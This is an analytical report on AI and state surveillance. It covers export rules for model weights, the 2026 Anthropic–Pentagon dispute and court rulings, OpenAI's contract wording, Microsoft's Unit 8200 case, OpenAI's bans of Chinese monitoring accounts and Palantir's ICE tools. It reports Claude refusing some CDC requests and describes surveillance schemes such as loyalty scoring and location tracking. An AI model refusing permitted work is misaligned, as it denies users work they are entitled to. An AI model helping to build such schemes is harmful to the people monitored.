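| Receives the weights | No licence needed | Licence needed, often with a presumption of refusal | An export, but an ordinary model falls outside Article 5 |
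| Downloads free weights | No licence needed | No licence needed for the weights | An ordinary model falls outside Article 5 |

The main difficulty with hosted models is that US export rules cover sending items to someone. Since 2009 BIS has treated remote computing as a service rather than an export, because the customer receives no software. On that view, a provider could let even a listed ministry use a hosted model without a licence, but could not send it software to install. US sanctions, which the Treasury Department runs separately, can also forbid Americans to provide services to a named person or organisation, so a provider has to check those lists as well.

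EU law counts making software available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, but it is unclear whether this covers a customer who only sends questions to a program on a European server. A court might rule that it does. The ministry's access would still be lawful under Article 5, because covert surveillance was not the main purpose of the model.

Export law covers hosting least clearly, which is rather perverse because a provider that hosts a model is in the best position to know what the ministry is doing. It can see the posts and the instructions to grade them. If the model were a surveillance product, seeing these would give the provider the positive knowledge that triggers the EU's duty to notify.

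Shipping a model's weights is clearly an export, so the Entity List applies. A US provider would need a licence to send the weights to a listed ministry, even though the weights are on no control list, but could send them to an unlisted ministry without one. US rules also require a licence for certain uses of products that are on no control list, such as making weapons of mass destruction, but ranking citizens by loyalty is not one of those uses. The provider can't see how the model is used after delivery, so it could learn of the ministry's plans only by asking beforehand.

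Export controls place almost no limits on model weights that are free to download. US rules generally exclude technology that its owner has published for anyone to use, and the rescinded 2025 control covered only private weights. The EU's duty to notify is written for exporters who know their buyers, but a company that posts weights online usually doesn't know who has copied them. However, an integrator that adapted the free model into a loyalty-ranking system for the ministry and exported it from the EU could still fall under Article 5.

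The ministry would also need computers to run the weights. If its country were one of the five that BIS singled out in November, its supplier would need a licence for advanced chips. Even then, the ministry could rent time in a data centre elsewhere, because the restriction on remote access covers only companies based in embargoed countries or Macau.

### Providers' own limits on countries and owners

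Some providers refuse customers they could legally serve. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China or Russia. In mid-2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China from the programming interface that lets other software use its models.

Anthropic went further in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't offer its services, wherever the customer itself operates. It argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services. BIS issued its own 50% ownership rule for the Entity List later the same month, but that rule has been suspended for most of the time since, so Anthropic's policy is stricter than the law on this point.

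These limits can stop a hosted sale that export law would allow. They also don't require proving what a customer intends, which is harder than checking a company's location and owners. But they are crude, because they shut out harmless customers, such as a Chinese-owned toy shop in Germany, and allow an interior ministry in any supported country to sign up, whatever its record. Only the usage policy forbids that ministry from making loyalty rankings. Country lists also don't affect anyone who downloads a free model.

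### Have controls changed what surveillance buyers can get?

There is little public evidence, and most of it covers how the rules work rather than what buyers ended up with. When BIS listed the Xinjiang police and their suppliers in 2019, Wilbur Ross, then the commerce secretary, said this would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. This modest aim could be met even if the police bought just as many cameras, as long as the cameras contained no American technology.

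The listing could not stop the police from buying from Hikvision or SenseTime, which are Chinese companies selling to Chinese customers. It could only make American parts and software harder for those companies to get. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) feared that some goods were still reaching them, and later listed other companies because they might pass goods on to Hikvision and Huawei, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities*. In January 2025 BIS was still adding organisations to the list partly because they helped China develop chips for "high-tech surveillance applications".

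None of this proves the controls failed, since Chinese surveillance companies might have had better or cheaper equipment without them. Government contracts like those Beraja and colleagues used to study facial recognition and protest could show whether, after October 2019, police in Xinjiang paid more, waited longer or bought less capable equipment than police elsewhere whose suppliers were never listed.

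In Europe, SIPRI reported in October 2024 that governments had made little use of Article 5 in its first three years. It thought one likely reason was that exporters did not understand when the rule applied. Businesses had asked for concrete examples of products that might need a licence, but the final guidelines did not include the case studies they wanted. The rule may still have put some companies off selling to repressive governments, but that is difficult to measure because a company that abandons a sale does not apply for a licence.

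Language models are harder to restrict with export controls than cameras because good substitutes are free. A ministry that cannot buy from a US provider can download DeepSeek's R1 instead. Grading posts for loyalty doesn't require the best model, since even GPT-3 could sort text.

Controls could make more difference to the harder task of identifying who wrote an anonymous post. That task depends heavily on a model's reasoning, as Lermen and colleagues found, and the strongest models have their largest lead in reasoning. Without those models, a ministry might still be able to rank the posts, but it might identify fewer of the people who wrote them.

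## What did the Pentagon's AI contracts say about surveillance?

When a US company sells a model to the US government, export controls don't apply, so the limits on its use come from US law and the contract. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, publicly disputed what limits the contract should add to the law. The department wanted to use Claude for anything lawful, and Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The lawsuits that followed put both sides' emails and sworn statements on the record, so outsiders know more about this dispute than about any other between a provider and a state customer.

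### The 2025 agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The public learned little about the terms until September 2026, when *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted. The Pentagon had released the records because of a freedom-of-information lawsuit, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that helped with the lawsuit, has posted copies online.

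The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence, all meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". This was closer to joint development than to selling software. For example, all four contracts include an information-sharing clause under which the company and the department exchange data.

The limit on using Claude for surveillance came from Anthropic's usage policy. The Pentagon mostly used the model through other companies' platforms, and those companies had to accept a version of the policy written for defence work. By January 2026 that version allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The defence version had always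 banned mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this ban and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. A safeguard in the government version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the safeguard could not block anything. The ban therefore depended on the Pentagon and its contractors keeping their word.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a released document, an amended version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract numbered P00003. Under it, OpenAI was to supply "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". If a model refuses almost no requests, limits on monitoring have to come from the contract or from software outside the model.

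OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesperson called the document an early draft and said the Pentagon had removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. The government lawyer handling the case first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and days later said the document was not the final version. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI.

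OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since officials sometimes release the wrong file. But the request was for final contracts only, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. On 6 February 2026 both sides also signed a paper indicating that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003, which could have been either wording. OpenAI's later contract for classified networks has a section under the same heading, but the Pentagon has blacked out its entire text. Even if OpenAI is right that the released document was a draft, it shows what the Pentagon wanted.

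### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept two.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to all of the department's AI contracts. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he instructed staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". Such a clause lets an agency use a model for any legal purpose, without further limits from the provider. The instruction left no room for negotiated exceptions.

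Between December and March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft clauses. On surveillance, Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude itself might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". His public statement of 26 February, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), gave the example of the records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations that agencies can buy without a warrant. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work but held that where mass domestic surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with AI.

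The Pentagon did not ask for the right to spy on Americans. OpenAI, which was negotiating at the same time, reported that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, a clause banning it should not have interfered with the department's plans. Hegseth and Michael objected to giving a supplier any say over how the military used the product. In a sworn statement, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told a meeting on 4 December that officials would have to phone the company, in real time, to get an exception to one of the two limits. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

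An officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's lawyers to decide whether the work counts as "mass" surveillance. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in one of the lawsuits, objected to a company "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". It argued that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war. But Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policy.

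The two sides also disagreed about whether bulk purchases of Americans' data count as mass surveillance. Suppose an army unit that guards 50 bases buys a year of location data for phones near each base's fence. It asks a model to list the phones that came back most often and describe their owners' routines. Nearly all the owners would be Americans who live, jog or deliver parcels nearby. Anthropic's exception would probably forbid this, but an "any lawful use" clause would probably allow it, because the unit needs no warrant to buy the data.

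The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department or any other agency. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which the government might have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since they treated Anthropic as a security risk and Claude as essential to national security. He refused the demand and offered to help the department move to another provider.

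### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed a contract for the Pentagon's classified networks on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It published some of the wording the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added more on 2 March. It said it would not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

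The published clauses are narrower than that list. Most of them forbid what the law already forbids.

| Subject | Published limit | Does it go beyond existing law? |
|---|---|---|
| General use (28 February) | The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes" | No |
| Private information (28 February) | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, read consistently with existing legal authorities | Probably not |
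| Policing (28 February) | Only as allowed by the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in law enforcement, and other laws | No |
| High-stakes decisions (28 February) | The system may not take over decisions that existing law or department policy reserves for a human | No |
| Domestic surveillance (2 March) | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | Unclear |
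| Purchased data (2 March) | No deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased personal data | Yes |

The clause on high-stakes decisions offers little protection against population scoring. It applies only where existing rules require a human to approve the decision. Even then, a model could grade every person on a list and leave an official to approve the result, as in the fictional Office of Civic Order's scheme.

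The amendment of 2 March was a substantial improvement. It forbids the department to intentionally use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". This rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, and expressly covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which addresses the example Amodei had given four days earlier. The army unit that bought phone locations near its bases would now have trouble justifying its plan under these terms.

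But the unit could argue that it was looking for foreign agents and that the Americans' phones happened to be in the data, so the tracking was not "deliberate". A court might accept this, because US intelligence law has long distinguished between targeting Americans and collecting their data while targeting someone else. The term "U.S. persons" is also narrow. In US surveillance law it covers citizens and permanent residents but not people on student visas, whose social media accounts the government reviewed in "Catch and Revoke". OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships are broader, since they protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction.

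OpenAI said the contract applies the surveillance and weapons laws as they stood at the time, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The published wording supports this better for weapons than for surveillance. The contract cites a specific dated version of the Pentagon's weapons directive, but it cites the surveillance laws only by name, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which Congress has amended many times. An unpublished clause may deal with this.

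The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That promise appears in OpenAI's summary but not in the two sentences of new contract wording. The Intercept (2026) argued in March that OpenAI's changing messages that week had only raised more questions. On 3 March, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the new wording after a public backlash but had not formally signed it. The contract that journalists later obtained is dated 27 February, so it can't show whether the two sides signed the new wording.

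OpenAI relied on safeguards beyond the contract's wording. It said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software, keep security-cleared staff involved, and end the contract if the government broke the terms. It also told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the supply chain label and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

Far less is known about the other suppliers. TechYes' *Ai vs the pentagon killer robots mass surveillance and red lines* (2026), a running news page, lists xAI among the companies that agreed to "lawful" use and cites a press report that Google struck a similar deal. Both were among the eight companies whose deals the Pentagon announced in May. In her July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren complained that the department had released virtually no details of the terms. Google and xAI may have accepted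 the "lawful" use clause alone, or their contracts may include the same surveillance wording as OpenAI's.

### The two supply chain designations

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

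The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude suppliers of information technology. Both require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but they differ on who can count as a risk.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure against attacks on military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
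| Who may use it | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a technology product |
| Warning to the supplier | The law requires notice to Congress, not to the supplier | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay in an emergency |
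| Where to challenge it | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government on 27 August | The court upheld the exclusion by 2 to 1 on 25 September |

According to Amodei, the government had never before applied the label to an American company. The Pentagon's case rested largely on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and called the company "hostile". On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here".

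### Why did the California court side with Anthropic?

Judge Lin ruled mainly on free speech grounds. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that the Constitution protects its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving it would have done the same without the speech.

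Lin found direct evidence of motive in the government's statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, Michael attributed the rise in risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. No official had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

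The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying so publicly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. By that argument, Anthropic would have posed a risk even if it had accepted the clause.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found little support for the fear of sabotage. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The model did not change by itself, and the Pentagon tested each new one before using it. The government retreated from its claim of a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also kept working with Anthropic. According to news reports cited in the order, the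 NSA and NASA began deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in the spring.

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, and that the department had not followed the required procedure and had denied the company a hearing. She rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but thought the government had gone too far by punishing a company it no longer wanted to hire.

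### Why did the appeals court side with the Pentagon?

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, started from the idea that a supplier's good intentions don't make its product dependable. Katsas relied on three facts: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a continuing military operation overseas had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed.

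The majority then applied the definition in section 4713 to these facts. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains their reasoning. Anthropic argued that the law targets hostile states and other bad actors. The judges relied on dictionary definitions, under which "manipulate" can simply mean to control skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. On that reading, a company can be a supply chain risk because of what it does, whatever its reasons.

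Anthropic's constitutional claims failed too. The court held that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond, and that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI. The majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

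Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Using the majority's methods of interpretation and the law's history in Congress, she concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion "carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department finds unreasonable.

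### Can both rulings be right?

The two courts applied different laws. One concerns "any person" and the other "an adversary", so a company could fall under the first but not the second. Based on the wording alone, both courts could be correct, but their accounts of the facts are harder to reconcile.

Lin examined one of the refusals closely. In 2025, Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in the military operation when talking to a software supplier. The record doesn't show whether the concern was legal, moral or technical. Before the department acted, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection.

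The D.C. Circuit majority had a better point about refusals in general. It quoted Anthropic's chief scientist, who said the company trains Claude to respect values such as individual privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way might refuse some surveillance work that no contract forbids. But the Pentagon could test for such refusals itself before using the model, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why testing would not be enough.

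The timing doesn't show why the government acted, because Amodei refused a contract term and publicly criticised the Pentagon in the same statement on 26 February, and the punishment came a day later. The insults in the official announcements support Lin's view that the criticism mattered. The contract dispute alone could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

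The majority's reading of section 4713 could also discourage providers from building the controls that would make their promises credible. Anthropic's contract banned mass surveillance, but the company had no way to enforce the ban. OpenAI says it runs its own safety software for the Pentagon and can check that nobody crosses its limits. If enforcing limits against the department's wishes makes a supplier a risk, OpenAI's arrangement is more exposed than Anthropic's was.

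Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), published in Lawfare, argued that the congressional record supports a narrower reading of the law than the dictionary the majority used. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably do so, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

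The government had also appealed against a temporary order that Lin issued in March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with federal agencies and defence companies.

### How much bargaining power did Anthropic have?

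Anthropic could keep its limits while the Pentagon had few alternatives. According to Amodei, it was the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks, and the Pentagon worked under its restrictions without complaint for about two years. By February 2026, Hegseth could point to other suppliers willing to accept the clause. OpenAI signed within hours of the deadline, and by May eight companies had deals.

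Refusing also put far more money at risk than the contract was worth. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least ten times the ceiling of its 2025 agreement. The company had reason to estimate high, and Lin's temporary order prevented much of the loss. But more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, and one partner with a contract worth millions replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

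Still, the refusal seems to have influenced the terms that others received. OpenAI's first published wording did not mention purchased data, but the company added a clause covering it within three days of Amodei's statement becoming the centre of a public argument. Axios attributed the change to the backlash. The Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a limit on the practice Anthropic had objected to, so its demand for "any lawful use" was less absolute than Hegseth's memorandum suggests. It may have found the limit easier to accept because the amended wording stayed tied to "applicable laws" and gave OpenAI no say over individual operations.

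A better model also restored some of Anthropic's influence. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Having the best model doesn't guarantee good terms, though, because a government can punish a supplier even when it badly wants the supplier's technology.

### What do the redactions hide?

Nobody outside the government and the companies can yet compare the suppliers' surveillance terms. Biddle reported in September that the released records included only one contract for classified networks, OpenAI's, and that the Pentagon had yet to produce the other companies' equivalents. The missing terms matter most for Google and xAI because, unlike OpenAI, neither has published its surveillance wording.

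The public also does not know how OpenAI's contract defines surveillance or U.S. persons, whether both sides signed the amendment of 2 March, or what OpenAI promised to deliver under the heading "Mission Models". The Pentagon could answer most of these questions by releasing a few definitions and dates, which would reveal nothing about its operations.

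## What have suppliers done after reports of state monitoring?

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued about monitoring that a government might do in the future. Other suppliers have faced reports that a state customer was already using their products to monitor people, or planned to. The best documented case involves Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence.

### Microsoft and the recordings of Palestinians' calls

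On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit and roughly equivalent to the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the journalists interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and The Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

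The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it defined as suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store far more. He had been an intelligence officer in the West Bank in 2015, during a wave of stabbings, many by teenagers unknown to the security services. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate area within Azure. Staff described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". With that much space, the unit no longer had to choose whose calls to keep, so it moved from monitoring suspects to monitoring the population.

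Leaked documents showed that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio. The journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. One officer who had served in the West Bank said the archive was "where they find the excuse" when the army lacked a good reason to arrest someone.

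Microsoft said that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military said that it followed international law and that its agreements with companies were legally supervised. After publication, it also denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data, which seems inconsistent with what Microsoft later found.

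The company had already investigated once, after earlier press reports about Azure's part in the Gaza war. It interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

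Nine days after The Guardian's report in August, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, 50 days after the report, the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had searched the company's own financial records, documents, emails and messages, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. He said they had never opened the customer's files, because Microsoft respects its customers' privacy. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

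This doesn't fully explain why the first review found nothing, since many of the same records must have existed in May. According to an intelligence source who spoke to +972 Magazine, the unit had told Microsoft's Israeli managers that it was running out of space for audio files, which made the purpose "pretty clear". In Microsoft's defence, the August allegations were much more precise. Investigators who know to look for one unit's audio files in the Netherlands will find things that a general inquiry into harm would miss.

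Microsoft also had reasons not to investigate too closely. According to internal estimates from 2023, the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* suggests that cloud companies hoped to avoid scrutiny by not really knowing what customers did with their services. But by the summer of 2025, Microsoft was under pressure from employees, who were protesting, and from 60 investors with $80 million of shares, who had asked how it checked for misuse.

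### Did the monitoring of Palestinians stop?

Microsoft's decision to block Israel's use of its technology probably did not end the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon Web Services, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian story carried by the Irish Examiner. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to The Guardian's questions.

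One company's refusal mainly changed where the recordings were stored. Sariel had gone to Microsoft because the military's own servers could not hold everything, so if every large cloud company had refused, the unit might have had to go back to storing fewer people's calls.

The cut-off also covered only certain subscriptions, and Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. Lawfare nevertheless considers the decision important because it showed that a company can use a "kill switch" to limit a state's surveillance. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry had warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting the service. Microsoft instead acted under its own terms of service.

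The inquiry ended in 2026, and Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, reported the outcome on 4 June. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the September findings unchanged. It said the ministry had had an opportunity to show that its use complied with the terms. It also promised five changes, including:

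- a stricter review before signing national security contracts
- a closer look at how the company manages security clearances in some countries
- a channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously

The change on clearances seems to address the risk that an employee with a foreign government's clearance knows what a customer is doing but is forbidden to tell head office. Microsoft doesn't say that this happened in Israel.

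Microsoft had promised in August 2025 to publish its factual findings. In its summary, it said that the evidence concerned storage in the Netherlands and AI services, but not how much data there was or what it contained. The Decoder pointed out that nobody had examined the data, and that the report did not mention staff departures at Microsoft's Israeli business. In May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, and four other organisations asked Microsoft to release the findings. Soon afterwards, news outlets reported that Microsoft had fired the head of its Israeli business, and EFF complained that the public had to guess whether the investigation was the reason.

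### OpenAI's bans on Chinese accounts

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can examine what people type into it, so it doesn't depend on journalists the way Microsoft did. Its threat reports describe several groups of users who seemed to be working on monitoring tools for the Chinese state. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, and some of these users used VPNs to disguise their location and get around the block.

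OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) described accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a tool that would read posts on sites such as X, Facebook and Telegram. According to the pitches, the tool looked for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reported that OpenAI banned the accounts under its rules against "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals".

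The tool seems to have used a different company's model. Its code most often referred to a small version of Meta's Llama, which the developers could run on their own machines. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used the tool. The ban therefore ended the developers' access to help with promotional writing and programming, but probably did not stop the tool from working.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) added two cases that October:

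- One user wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client.
- Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". This would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people in that category travelled.

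The second proposal, which would use travel bookings as a source, closely resembles what the police platform in Xinjiang already does. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that a Chinese government body had used either tool.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a similar request. A group of accounts, whose vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system, asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data. It did not explain how to collect the data, which was the most obviously objectionable part, but it still helped a little with a system whose purpose the user had stated.

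OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, this person asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

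Other reports from this user described "cyber special operations" against Chinese dissidents at home and abroad, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running locally. In one operation, staff spread a fake obituary of a living dissident. This was mostly harassment, but harassing critics at that scale requires finding and watching them first. OpenAI eventually banned the account. After the refusal, it may have left the account open for a while to learn more, or it may not have noticed the account until later.

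OpenAI is the main source for these accounts, and it has an interest in showing that it catches authoritarian users. Its evidence is strongest in the law enforcement case, where investigators found matching hashtags and fake obituary posts on public websites. The sales pitches are weaker evidence because people selling surveillance tools exaggerate. OpenAI says the October cases are a limited snapshot of individual users and don't show that Chinese institutions had adopted ChatGPT on a large scale.

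These bans also cost OpenAI little revenue, because none of the monitoring cases in these four reports involves a government that had a contract with the company.

### Palantir and US immigration enforcement

Palantir has worked for ICE, the US immigration agency, since 2011. Its contracts since then total more than $287 million, according to the *Purge Palantir Fact Sheet* (2026) by AFSC, a Quaker organisation that campaigns against the company. Palantir's case management system gives ICE agents searchable profiles of people, drawn from many databases, including immigration, employment and location records. In 2025 the company agreed to build ImmigrationOS, an AI platform to "track immigrants' movements", under a $30 million contract that runs through 2027.

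In January 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported that another Palantir tool, ELITE, used government databases to produce dossiers and "leads" on people who might be deportable, according to Fortune (2026). The databases reportedly included that of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. If that is right, ICE was searching the records of people who had only signed up for health insurance.

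ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), gives a much milder account of ELITE. Its inventory of AI systems says the tool's language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. DHS says that officers check the results before they act and that the AI is not a primary basis for enforcement. The ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, thinks the inventory significantly understates what ELITE does, and cites a user guide, reported by 404 Media, which says the tool is "integrating new data sources".

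The two accounts may describe different parts of the same product. An AI inventory covers the AI, and a language model that only reads addresses could be part of a larger system that uses ordinary software to gather Medicaid records and build dossiers. The department's description would then be accurate but omit what matters most to the people in the database.

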